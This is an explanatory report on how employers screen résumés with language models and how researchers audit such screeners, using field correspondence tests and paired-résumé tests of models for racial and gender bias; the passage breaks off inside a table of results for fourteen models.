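# Auditing résumé screening by language models when applicants cannot see the decision

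## How résumé screening by language model works, and who can see the decision

Résumé screening is the stage of hiring when an employer narrows a large pool of applicants to the few whom a recruiter will consider closely or invite to interview. Some employers now do part of this work with large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. Given a résumé and a job description, a model can return a score, a ranking or a summary. Rejected applicants usually get a short email that gives no reason. Researchers, regulators and applicants' lawyers who want to check the system have to infer how it works from the parts they can access.

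A *screener* is the whole system that scores, ranks or filters applications. It includes the model, the instructions the model receives (the prompt), the cut-off that turns scores into decisions, and the surrounding software. An audit of the model alone can miss the effects of the other parts, so it helps to follow one application through the whole system.

### From upload to rejection email

Suppose a woman applies for a payroll clerk job at a large company. She uploads her résumé as a PDF and fills in a form, and both go into an applicant tracking system, the database where employers store and track applications. A parser extracts the text of the PDF and sorts it into fields such as job title, dates and degree. If the parser garbles a two-column layout and drops one of her jobs, no later step will restore it.

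Employers often apply fixed rules next, such as requiring a work permit, a licence or a degree, and these need no language model. Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany for *Hidden Workers* (2021) and found that 48% of employers filtered out candidates for middle-skill jobs with employment gaps of more than six months. Recruiters never see the applications that such a filter removes, whatever the reason for the gap.

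If the clerk gets past the rules, the screener sends her text and the job description to the model, which returns a score of, say, 68 out of 100. Someone must then set a cut-off to turn that score into a decision. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes a process with the same steps at pymetrics, a vendor that scored applicants on online games instead of résumés. Each application got a score between 0 and 1 and was labelled "recommend" if it scored above 0.5 or "do not recommend" if it scored below. On average, 41.8% of applications fell below 0.5. Some employers preferred three colour-coded bands or five tiers.

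A cut-off can also be a fixed number of places, such as the top 50 applicants. The difference matters to an auditor because under a fixed threshold of 70, the clerk's 68 fails regardless of who else applies, while under a top-50 rule it may pass in a slow week and fail in a busy one, with no change in the model or her résumé. Under either rule, a small change in score affects the outcome only near the cut-off. With the threshold at 70, two more points would have been enough for the clerk to pass, but an applicant with 40 could gain 20 points and still be rejected.

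A human reviewer usually comes in after the cut-off. A recruiter opens a list sorted by score, perhaps with a short machine-written summary beside each name, and works down it. How far they get depends largely on the number of applications. The positions in the pymetrics data drew an average of 2,404 applications each, and Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection because nobody could read them all. With fewer applications, recruiters look further down the list, and the same paper cites earlier work in which they short-listed 18% to 31% of applicants ranked in the bottom half.

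Surveys do little to establish how often a person reviews an application. In a 2026 survey reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, 6% of hiring managers said AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review, and 19% said it screens some out using rules people have set. In another survey, reported in WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), 65% said AI rejects applicants before any human review. Differences in wording may explain some of that gap but are unlikely to explain all of it, and neither survey's figures deserve much weight.

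Finally, a recruiter or an automated rule changes the clerk's status to "rejected", and the tracking system sends her a template email. The email is the same whether a gap filter, a low score or a person's judgement ended her application.

### Three ways to use the model

The cheapest design ranks résumés by their similarity to the job description, without prompting a model to judge them. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The screener compares each résumé's embedding with the job description's, usually by cosine similarity, which multiplies the matching entries, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. With only two numbers per text, a job at (4, 3) and a résumé at (3, 4) give 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, while a résumé at (5, 0) gives 20 ÷ 25 = 0.80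 and ranks lower. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and no single entry stands for "payroll experience". Nobody writes down the criteria, and a hobby, a university's name and a list of spreadsheet skills all affect the same set of numbers.

In the second design, the screener prompts a generative model, the kind behind chatbots, with the résumé, the job description and an instruction such as "rate this candidate from 0 to 100" or "answer yes or no". The employer can list its criteria in the prompt, and the model can produce a paragraph of reasons, but neither the list nor the reasons guarantee that those criteria determined the score. Generative models also often choose words with some randomness, so the same résumé can get different scores on different runs.

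The third design has the model compare applicants with each other. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) formalise it as a function that takes two candidates for a job and either returns one of them or abstains. They note that many deployed systems do not allow abstention. A model that has to choose between two equally qualified people must do so on some basis other than their qualifications.

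The screener can turn pairwise comparisons into a shortlist with a sorting algorithm or a rating scheme like the Elo system used in chess. Comparing every pair among 2,404 applicants would take about 2.9 million calls to the model, while an efficient sort needs roughly 25,000. Sorting with so few comparisons relies on the model's preferences being consistent. If the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, then, as Castleman and colleagues point out, there is no top candidate, and the shortlist depends on which pairs the algorithm happened to compare.

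### What each party can see

No one in this chain usually sees all of it. The table shows what each party can usually see when an employer buys screening software from a vendor that rents a model from its developer.

| Party | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Her own application, the job advert, the final email | The score, the prompt, the cut-off, the other applicants |
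| Employer | Its own applicants, the scores or labels on its screen, its filter rules, whom it hired | The vendor's full prompt, the model's internals, results at other employers |
| Software vendor | The prompt, the default cut-off, logged scores across its customers | The internals of a rented model; often, who got the job |
| Model developer | The model's weights and training data and, depending on the contract, the text that customers send | The cut-off and the employer's final decision |
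| Outside researcher | Outputs of publicly available models on résumés she supplies | A particular employer's prompt, cut-off and real applicants |

Other arrangements change who can see the decision. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) proposes a screener that runs an open model on the company's own machines, because sending résumés to a commercial model may expose personal data. The model's developer then sees nothing. Castleman and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that individual recruiters paste résumés into chatbots without their employer's approval. The interviewers for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of recruiters' use of generative AI, planned to ask participants whether they worked from a personal or a business account. If a recruiter uses a personal account, even the employer may have no record of the prompt.

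Each research method leaves something out. Bommasani and colleagues observe that a study inside one employer cannot show whether a rejection there predicts a rejection elsewhere. In a *correspondence test*, researchers send employers applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, and they see the employer's response but not the process behind it. An audit of the algorithm outside live use does not show what happens in deployment. In their own study, Bommasani and colleagues could compare rejections across employers and examine live use because pymetrics shared its records under an agreement that gave it no veto over the research. Few vendors have given researchers similar access.

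### Levels of access for an auditor

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) sets out the standard terms for an auditor's access to an AI system. With *black-box access*, an auditor can submit inputs and study the outputs. *Grey-box access* adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as its embeddings, some of its internal activity, or the probabilities it assigned to each possible answer. *White-box access* is full access to the system, including the weights (the numbers set during training) and the ability to retrain the model. *Outside-the-box access* is information about how people developed and deployed the system, and it can accompany any of the other three. For a résumé screener, it would include design documents, the history of the cut-off, and perhaps past decisions.

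The rejected applicant stands below the whole scale. She has one input, one output and no second try.

Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs, though less than their papers' titles suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should get at least black-box access, because querying a system repeatedly takes few resources, works on any kind of model, and produces evidence of how the system actually behaves. This is compatible with the view that black-box access alone is not enough. The same paper warns that overly broad access can damage a company's competitive position or help attackers, and it notes that even white-box access typically leaves out the training data. Auditors can get an intermediate level of access if the company cooperates. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes an earlier audit of pymetrics, carried out with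 the company's help, as grey-box.

For résumé screening, these levels of access also need to distinguish the model from the employer's screener. A researcher who queries a public model through its developer's interface has black-box access to the model but no access to any employer's screener, so she has to guess the prompt, the parser and the cut-off. A researcher who sends fictitious applications to a real employer does reach the screener, but she learns only whether each application gets a callback, which also depends on the recruiter and the rest of the hiring process. Even full white-box access to the model would not reveal the employer's cut-off.

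### How many employers do this

Articles on the subject often open with the claim that about 90% of US employers use screening software. Bommasani and colleagues write that over 90% "rely on hiring algorithms". Stanford HAI's article about their study, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), says "Ninety percent of U.S. employers use AI screening tools". Castleman and colleagues qualify the claim with "allegedly".

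The number appears to come from Fuller and colleagues, who surveyed 2,275 executives in January and February 2020. They reported that more than 90% of employers used a recruitment management system to initially filter or rank candidates (94% for middle-skill jobs and 92% for high-skill ones). But they also reported that 63% of employers overall, and 75% in the United States, had such a system, so the 90% must be a share of the employers that had one. 94% of that 63% is about 59% of the sample, and the US figure would be around 70% if American users filtered at the same rate. The survey excluded companies with fewer than 50 employees.

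The figure also does not concern language models of the current kind, because the fieldwork ended almost three years before ChatGPT appeared. The report describes tracking systems as powered by AI and language processing, but the filters it lists are for degrees, licences, keywords and gaps in employment.

More recent surveys give much lower numbers. In a December 2025 survey for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, SHRM, the US association for human-resources professionals, found that 39% of respondents' organisations used AI in human resources and 27% used it in recruiting. (The report gives its sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.) The 27% figure is probably the best recent one for recruiting, but it covers any kind of AI and any recruiting task, including writing job adverts.

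The 44% figure that circulates for résumé screening alone comes from an earlier SHRM survey, of February 2025, and has the same denominator problem as the 90%. In that survey, 43% of organisations used AI in human resources at all, so the 51% reported for recruiting and the 66% for writing job descriptions cannot be shares of all organisations. SHRM does not state the base, but each figure is probably a share of the group before it. On that reading, 51% of the organisations using AI in human resources used it for recruiting, and 44% of those used it to screen résumés, which would mean about 10% of all organisations did so. This fits the later survey well, since it puts AI use in recruiting at 22% of organisations, which could plausibly have risen to the later 27%.

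The only 2025 figure specifically on generative AI is from LinkedIn, relayed by the vendor Stealth Agents. It shows that 37% of organisations were integrating or experimenting with generative AI in recruiting, up from 27% a year before. This figure includes experiments and covers all recruiting tasks. *Future of Recruitment Technologies 2025-26* (2025), a sponsored survey of 225 human-resources professionals, found that 63% used AI in hiring to some extent, but it doesn't separate tools such as ChatGPT from AI built into older software. None of these surveys measures how many employers use a language model to score résumés. The true share for 2026 could be a tenth or a third. Castleman and colleagues attribute the lack of reliable statistics to business secrecy.

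### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

US practice compares a screener's results across groups in the same way whatever technology it uses. The *selection rate* is the share of a group's applicants whom the screener advances. The *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of *adverse impact*, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

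Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for the payroll job, and the screener advances 120 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 60% and 40%, a difference of 20 percentage points. The women's impact ratio is 40% ÷ 60% = 0.67, which is below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold.

Chance can produce such a ratio when numbers are small, so Bommasani and colleagues, following guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, also require statistical significance. Their test divides the difference in selection rates by its standard error:

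z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups pooled. A difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if z is at least 1.96. In the payroll example, z is 3.3. With a tenth of the applicants, 12 of 20 men and 4 of 10 women selected, the impact ratio is still 0.67, but z drops to 1.0 and the gap could easily be due to chance. The impact ratio also depends on the cut-off, so a screener that advances everybody has a ratio of 1 however much its scores favor one group.

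*Disparate treatment*, a different wrong, is treating a person differently because of a protected trait. A screener that lowers a résumé's score when the name at the top is a woman's does this, even if women in that applicant pool are so well qualified that their selection rate matches the men's. The six-month gap filter, by contrast, applies one rule to everybody. But if more women than men have such gaps, the gap acts as a *proxy* for sex, a feature that is not itself protected but is correlated with a protected trait. Adverse impact can follow even if the system never refers to sex. Liability for adverse impact has become less certain since a 2025 executive order called it into question, and Bommasani and colleagues regard the consequences for employment policy as unclear. New York City still requires yearly audits that report impact ratios.

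An audit of a screener can address three questions, and answering one does not answer the others. The first is whether selection rates differ between groups, which requires real outcomes and the applicants' group membership, both held by employers and vendors. The second is whether an *identity cue*, such as a name or a club membership that suggests race or sex, changes the output. Auditors can test this with only black-box access by submitting *paired résumés*, two versions of one résumé that differ only in the cue. The third is which *decision criteria* the screener uses, meaning which features of an application change the output and by how much. A screener could pass the first two tests and still reject the payroll clerk over a gap in her employment, the layout of her PDF or the name of her last employer.

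## Sending fictitious applicants to real employers

An outsider who wants to test an employer's own screener, with its actual prompt and cut-off, has to apply for a job. Social scientists have sent employers fictitious applications since at least 1970, and the method needs no cooperation from the employer. It also lets the researcher decide everything the employer sees about an applicant. Employers see things about real applicants that researchers do not, so a gap between groups of real applicants always has possible explanations other than discrimination.

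### From job advert to callback

Bertrand and Mullainathan used newspapers and fax machines for *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), but later tests follow much the same steps. They first sampled jobs in sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service work from the Sunday adverts in *The Boston Globe* and *The Chicago Tribune* between July 2001 and May 2002, leaving out any that asked applicants to phone or come in person.

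The researchers built the résumés from real ones that job seekers had posted online more than six months earlier. They removed the names and contact details and moved the résumés between cities. For example, they gave Boston résumés Chicago schools and employers and used them to answer Chicago job adverts, so no employer received a real person's résumé. They then sorted the résumés into a better and a weaker pool, and widened the gap by adding details such as volunteer work, a certificate or a foreign language to the better ones.

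The researchers used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to find the first names most distinctive of Black and of white babies. To check that people associated the names with those races, they asked 30 people in public places in Chicago about each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctive in the birth records but which many respondents did not take for Black names.

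Each advert normally got four different résumés, two from the stronger pool and two from the weaker one, and a random draw decided which résumé in each pair would carry a Black name. The résumés had to differ because sending an employer the same one under two names would have revealed the test. Since the names were assigned at random, the résumés with Black names were on average as good as the others, so a gap in callbacks too large to be due to chance must come from the names.

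To record employers' replies, the researchers gave each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality its own voicemail number and matched every message to an application. They missed any replies sent by post because the applicants' addresses were fictitious.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers 4,870 fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names got callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%, a gap of 3.2 percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.67. They estimated that a white-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience did.

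For 83% of the adverts, no applicant received a callback. Bertrand and Mullainathan count these employers as treating the races equally, but the equal outcome is weak evidence of how an employer treats race, since the employer may have filled the job already or disliked all four résumés. Among the 220 adverts that produced at least one callback, employers favoured white applicants in 111 cases, favoured Black applicants in 46 and treated them alike in 63.

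The design can also test criteria other than race. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that Black applicants gain less from good credentials. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main gap, because the difference between the two gains could be due to chance (z is about 1.1 on their counts). The better résumés also differed in several ways at once, so the comparison cannot show which credential mattered.

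### 83,000 applications to 108 companies

Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), moved the design online and used it to test particular companies. They identified 108 Fortune 500 companies with enough entry-level vacancies around the country and a hiring portal they could use. They aimed to sample 125 vacancies from each company, all in different counties, so that no single store or manager could have much effect on a company's result. The fieldwork ran in five waves from October 2019 to April 2021, with a break at the start of the pandemic.

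Each vacancy normally received eight applications, sent in pairs a day or two apart. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other had a distinctively white name. Software randomly chose the other details, including age, schooling, work history and page layout. The outcome was whether the employer tried to reach the applicant by phone, email or text within 30 days.

Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap is 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for the other features. With 83,643 applications, a gap of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the impact ratio of 0.92 would still pass the four-fifths rule, which sets the threshold at 0.80.

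The average effect of a Black name in the experiment is 2.1 points, but some later papers give the gap as 1.6 points. They may have taken the lower figure from an analysis in the original paper that lets the effect of race vary with other features. In that analysis, 1.6 points is the gap for one reference group, men under 40 with no associate degree, no listed club and no stated pronouns.

The racial gap in contact rates varied widely across companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points after correction for sampling noise. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women had almost the same contact rate overall, but the gap between them had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies, because some favoured men and others favoured women. An audit that pooled all 108 companies would have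 missed this discrimination by sex.

An old objection to these tests is that a name may suggest social class as well as race. Kline and colleagues used 19 first names for each combination of race and sex, and could not detect differences in contact rates among the names in any group. If employers were responding mainly to class, some Black names should have done clearly worse than others.

### Grades for named employers

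The 2022 paper did not name the companies. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) named and graded 97 of them, leaving out those with very low contact rates or too few sampled jobs.

The researchers measured each company's bias as the logarithm of its contact rate for white names minus the logarithm of its rate for Black names. This is roughly the percentage gap, so a company that rarely calls anyone doesn't look fair merely because its rates are low. The average estimate was 0.095, or about 10%, but the average standard error was 0.104, so even about a thousand applications to a typical company were too few to distinguish its gap from zero.

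To account for the noise, the researchers pulled each company's estimate towards those of companies measured with similar precision, and pulled less precise estimates more strongly. AutoNation had the largest raw gap, for example, but Genuine Parts (Napa Auto) ranked worst because its estimate was more precise. They then sorted the companies into three grades, generally ranking one below another only if they were at least 80% confident in the order. Genuine Parts and AutoNation got the worst grade, with an average penalty of 24% against Black names, and 14 companies got the best, with an average of 3%. The other 81 got the middle grade.

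Kline and colleagues expect the grades to put 3.9% of all pairs of companies in the wrong order. This figure makes the grades look somewhat more accurate than they are, because most pairs share a grade and so cannot be in the wrong order. For pairs with one company in the worst grade and one in the middle grade, the expected error rate is 11%.

A second version of the report card also uses each company's industry, and nine companies get its worst grade. One is Disney, even though its own results slightly favoured Black names, with a very large margin of error. Most of its sampled jobs were in shops, and the other retailers in its category did badly. The authors acknowledge that this method can be misleading for companies that are unusual for their industry, and say that the grades are not a legal assessment.

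### How many applications a test needs

Small gaps take large samples. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between contact rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level. If every application is independent, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. For rates of 25% and 23%, this gives 7.84 × 0.3646 ÷ 0.0004, or about 7,150 applications per group. The gap that Bertrand and Mullainathan found, 9.65% against 6.45%, needs only about 1,130 per group, and they had 2,435.

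A test of one employer has much less statistical power. Each company in the 2022 experiment received about 500 applications per group. With that many applications and contact rates near 24%, the smallest gap a researcher could reliably detect is about 7.6 percentage points, more than three times the average gap in the experiment.

Sending balanced pairs to the same vacancy makes the estimated gap between groups much more precise. Some employers call nearly every applicant and others call none, and these differences cancel out when both groups apply to the same vacancies. Kline and colleagues balanced race within each vacancy but assigned sex at random, and the standard error was 0.17 percentage points for the racial gap and 0.30 for the gap between men and women. At the precision they achieved for race, detecting a 2-point gap takes roughly 2,300 applications per group, while 500 per group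 can detect a gap of about 4.3 points.

The method requires too many applications to map a screener's decision criteria one by one. About 8% of the applications in the 2022 experiment listed an LGBTQ club, and the estimated penalty of 0.5 points could easily have been chance. A researcher who wanted to know whether one company marks applicants down for a six-month employment gap would also struggle to distinguish a small effect from chance, with only a limited number of vacancies to apply to. The vendor might also replace the model before she finished.

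### Who rejected the applicant

A callback means that an application got through every stage, from the parser to the recruiter. Silence means that it failed somewhere. If the screener advances a share of applicants and the recruiter contacts a share of those, the callback rate is the product of the two, and very different processes can produce the same product. The numbers here are invented:

| Applicants | Screener advances | Recruiter contacts, of those advanced | Callback rate |
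|---|---|---|---|
| White names | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Black names, biased screener | 46% | 50% | 23% |
| Black names, biased recruiter | 50% | 46% | 23% |
| Black names, opposite biases | 40% | 62.5% | 25% |

The second and third rows look identical to an outside tester. In the last row, the screener is heavily biased against Black applicants, the recruiter favors them, and the test shows no gap. The timing of a rejection may help identify its source, since an email sent four minutes after the application probably came from software. But an employer can delay its automatic emails, and a quick rejection could come from a fixed rule rather than a model's score.

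Kline and colleagues also examined whether hiring software influenced the results. Of their 108 companies, 83 used an outside provider's hiring platform, so they measured how much of the variation in racial gaps between companies was associated with the choice of platform. The paper reports 0.1%, which appears to be a misplaced decimal point, because its standard deviations of 0.59 points across platforms and 1.85 across companies imply about 10%. That share is still modest and supports their conclusion that the platforms were not the main reason companies differed.

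Similar gaps across hiring platforms do not show that the screening software was unbiased. A bias common to all the platforms would add to the overall gap without creating any difference between them. Two employers can also set up the same platform with different filters and cut-offs, and the platform that hosts a hiring website may not be the product that scores the applications.

They also found that companies that called applicants back from a few central phone numbers had much smaller racial gaps than those that called from many. This would make sense if local managers were responsible for much of the discrimination, though centralised companies may differ in other ways too.

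A test can also miss a screener that marks Black names down slightly, because a few points change the outcome only for applicants near the cut-off. If the fictitious applicants all score well above or well below it, the test will not detect the bias. Kline and colleagues make the general point that a test can fail to detect bias among applicants whose level of qualification differs from that of the fictitious ones.

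Whether a recruiter or a model caused a difference in responses matters less for holding an employer to account. If a name changes whether the company contacts an applicant, that is disparate treatment in either case.

### Getting past the portal

Online portals make it easy to submit thousands of applications but also give employers ways to spot fictitious ones. Of 123 companies with enough vacancies in enough places, the 2022 team judged 108 feasible to test, and technical barriers cut testing short at nine of those. The results therefore apply to employers whose portals accepted the applications.

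Each applicant needed an account, and no two applicants to the same company could share a name, email address or phone number. The team rented about 200 phone numbers for each wave, registered email domains that resembled those of internet providers, and sent the applications through hundreds of IP addresses. Student volunteers filled in the forms by hand in the first wave, and after that software filled in most of them at a human pace. Some portals required a Social Security number, so the team used dead people's numbers from a public database. An employer that checked identity documents or asked for a recorded video before screening would have stopped the test at once.

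Duplicate detection is a growing problem when a language model screens the résumés. The 2022 team varied layouts, job histories and wording, which is probably enough to get past a busy recruiter. A system that compares embeddings could still flag several applicants for describing their work in suspiciously similar terms.

Many employers also required personality or skills tests. The team chose the answers at random while ensuring that every applicant passed, which kept the applications in consideration. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether those tests screen people out unfairly.

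Senior jobs are harder still, because employers can look up an experienced applicant's career. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, notes that fake résumés limit the industries and positions researchers can study and can anger recruiters trying to fill real vacancies.

### The legal position of testers

Two legal questions come up: whether a researcher may send fictitious applications at all, and whether anybody can use the results against an employer.

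*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is the main US ruling on creating fictitious accounts in violation of a website's terms of service. Academic researchers wanted to use such accounts to test hiring websites for discrimination, but feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. A federal district court in Washington, D.C., held that violating the terms in this way would not be a crime under that act. The decision does not bind other courts, and a site can still close a researcher's accounts or sue for breach of contract. The court also did not decide whether a researcher may give an employer a dead person's Social Security number.

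Kline and colleagues say the legal standing of organisations that test employers is unresolved. They also think it is unclear whether statistics from a correspondence test would be enough to win a disparate-treatment case, though such evidence could help to build one or help a regulator decide where to look. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can open a case on its own initiative when no victim has come forward, but it seldom does. Its commissioners filed an average of 13 such charges a year from 2016 to 2019. New York City's Commission on Human Rights has an explicit mandate to test for discrimination in the labour market.

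### Tests aimed at AI screening

Fieldwork for the 2022 experiment ended more than a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. No field test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have targeted employers or applicant-tracking products known to use AI, though a small one could easily have gone unnoticed.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026) is the closest in design to a traditional correspondence test. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, argue that such tests are too slow and expensive for systems that companies retrain often, and they automate the process. Language models write neutral résumés and then add one identity cue at a time, such as sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. An embedding model then ranks the versions against a job description.

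In a trial with 100 base candidates and five jobs, identity cues barely changed the scores or the shortlist. Results were borderline on two other measures, how far candidates moved in the ranking and how well the ranking placed qualified people at the top. One of these results came from the neutral résumés, which contained no identity cue, so identity cannot explain it. Yashwant and colleagues ran the test on a ranking process they built and consider representative of commercial tracking systems. They did not use a commercial system or send the résumés to an employer. They warn that a language model asked to add only an identity cue may change how qualified the candidate seems, a risk that does not arise when a researcher swaps one name for another.

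In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment on AI in recruitment with about 3,000 real applicants, whom they randomly assigned to different kinds of interview. The AI assessed interview answers rather than résumés.

A field test would need variation in the use of screening software to separate the screener's effect from the recruiter's. An employer might use AI screening for some vacancies and not for similar ones, or switch it on partway through the study. If the racial gap changed with the software while the recruiters stayed the same, the screener would be the likely cause. Outsiders rarely know when an employer makes such a switch. Other researchers have instead submitted paired résumés directly to the models, without involving employers.

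## Changing only the name on a résumé given to a model

A researcher can test the model directly by sending it a résumé and a job advert, recording the answer, and then sending the same résumé with a different name. This requires no rented phone numbers or months of fieldwork. The two résumés can be identical apart from the name because the model handles each request separately, whereas an employer might notice the duplication. The recorded answer is also unaffected by a recruiter's judgement.

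The method also makes large samples easier to collect. Researchers in the 2022 field experiment took 18 months to send about 84,000 applications to employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) collected about 1.9 million yes-or-no decisions from 14 models.

Researchers usually set the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. The model then picks the most probable word each time, so in principle repeating the test gives the same answers. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) warn in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that answers can still vary at temperature zero, and two of the services they used added randomness they could not control.

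Providers also change their models. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) had models from five providers decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Only one of the four models in the first round, in September 2025, was still available under the same name a year later, and its pattern of bias had changed significantly. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping their own copy of an open-weight model.

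### The first tests, 2024 and 2025

In 2024, Bloomberg published a test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models. Its reporters had GPT-4 write eight nearly identical résumés for each of four jobs. They gave each résumé a name typical of one of eight groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white men and women), shuffled the résumés and asked the model to rank them. They ran about 1,000 rankings per job. With eight groups, a model unaffected by names would rank each group first about 12.5% of the time.

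For a financial analyst job, GPT ranked names typical of Asian women first more than twice as often as names typical of Black men, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*. The groups GPT favored varied across the four jobs. For a human-resources job, for example, it preferred women's names.

Bloomberg did not publish significance tests, so Lerner ran them on the published counts in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, a post for the recruiting company interviewing.io. With GPT-3.5, the differences between the groups were far too large to be chance for the financial analyst and human-resources jobs, but not for software engineers or retail managers. With GPT-4, chance could explain the differences in all four jobs. Bloomberg also reported that Black women came first for the software job only 11% of the time. With 1,000 rankings the standard error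 is about one percentage point, so 11% is not clearly below the 12.5% expected by chance.

Lerner concludes that Bloomberg's data contain no evidence of racial bias, which goes too far, since the post's own table shows clear differences between groups for two jobs. (A single test across eight groups cannot show whether race or sex caused them.)

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested screeners that rank résumés by embedding similarity. They took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations and put a name at the top of each résumé. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans, and the first name suggested a Black or white man or woman. Three embedding models compared the résumés with the job descriptions. For each job description, the researchers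 kept the most similar 10% of résumés and checked whether each group appeared equally often.

White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of the 27 tests (three models in nine occupations), and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% and women's names in 11.1%. Among men's names, white names did better than Black names in all 27 tests.

The 85.1% is the share of tests in which the difference was significant, whether small or large. It does not mean that a white applicant beats an identical Black applicant 85% of the time.

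The result also depends on which white names the researchers chose. In the main test, the white names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large collection of text of the kind used to train models, which roughly matches the ratio of the two groups in the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used white names that were only as common as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names ahead in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The first set of names is closer to a real pool of applicants, but the second is a better test of whether the models respond to race, because it removes a difference in how often the names appear in such text.

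In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues got real applications for teaching jobs from a large Texas school district through a public records request. They kept the 801 applicants who had sent a résumé and recorded a video interview. GPT-3.5 first rated these real applicants from 1 to 5. If the district had advanced only those with a 5, women would have done better than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants better than white applicants. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants would have done better than Black and Hispanic applicants, and with a cut-off of 3 the groups would have been nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, and differences in qualifications could have caused any of the gaps.

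The researchers changed names, pronouns and other clues to make eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Eight models generally rated women somewhat above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates somewhat above white ones. The racial differences were smaller in the two models from the French company Mistral.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with the applicants' identities assigned at random. GPT scored women higher than men with similar experience, education and skills, but it gave Black men lower scores. At some cut-offs, the differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by one or two percentage points. The researchers' summary, VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, describes the same pattern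 in several leading models. An audit that compared only Black with white applicants, or only women with men, would not show that the penalty fell on Black men.

These studies used different tasks, names and models, so their disagreements are hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues gave one task to many models.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues used 6,007 real US adverts for entry-level jobs, chosen to match the mix of companies in the 2022 field experiment. For nearly every advert, they created four pairs of fictitious candidates. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white first and last name and the other a distinctively Black one. The names came from the lists that Bertrand and Mullainathan, and Kline and colleagues, had used to test employers.

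Each request paired one advert with one candidate. The researchers told the model that it was a hiring manager and asked whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Each of the 14 models evaluated all 24,024 pairs. For the gender test, the researchers made male and female versions of the Black and white candidates, which gave 48,048 pairs.

In the table, a positive race gap means that white names got more yes answers, and a positive gender gap means that men's names did. The third column is the rate of yes answers in the race test. The fourth, calculated from the paper's counts, is the share of Black–white pairs in which the two candidates got different answers.

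| Model | Release date given | Yes answers | Pairs with different answers | Race gap (pp) | Gender gap (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 5.8% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | 9.5% | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | 3.8% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | 15.2% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2024 | 46% | 4.1% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
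| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | 3.7% | −0.16 | −0.53 |
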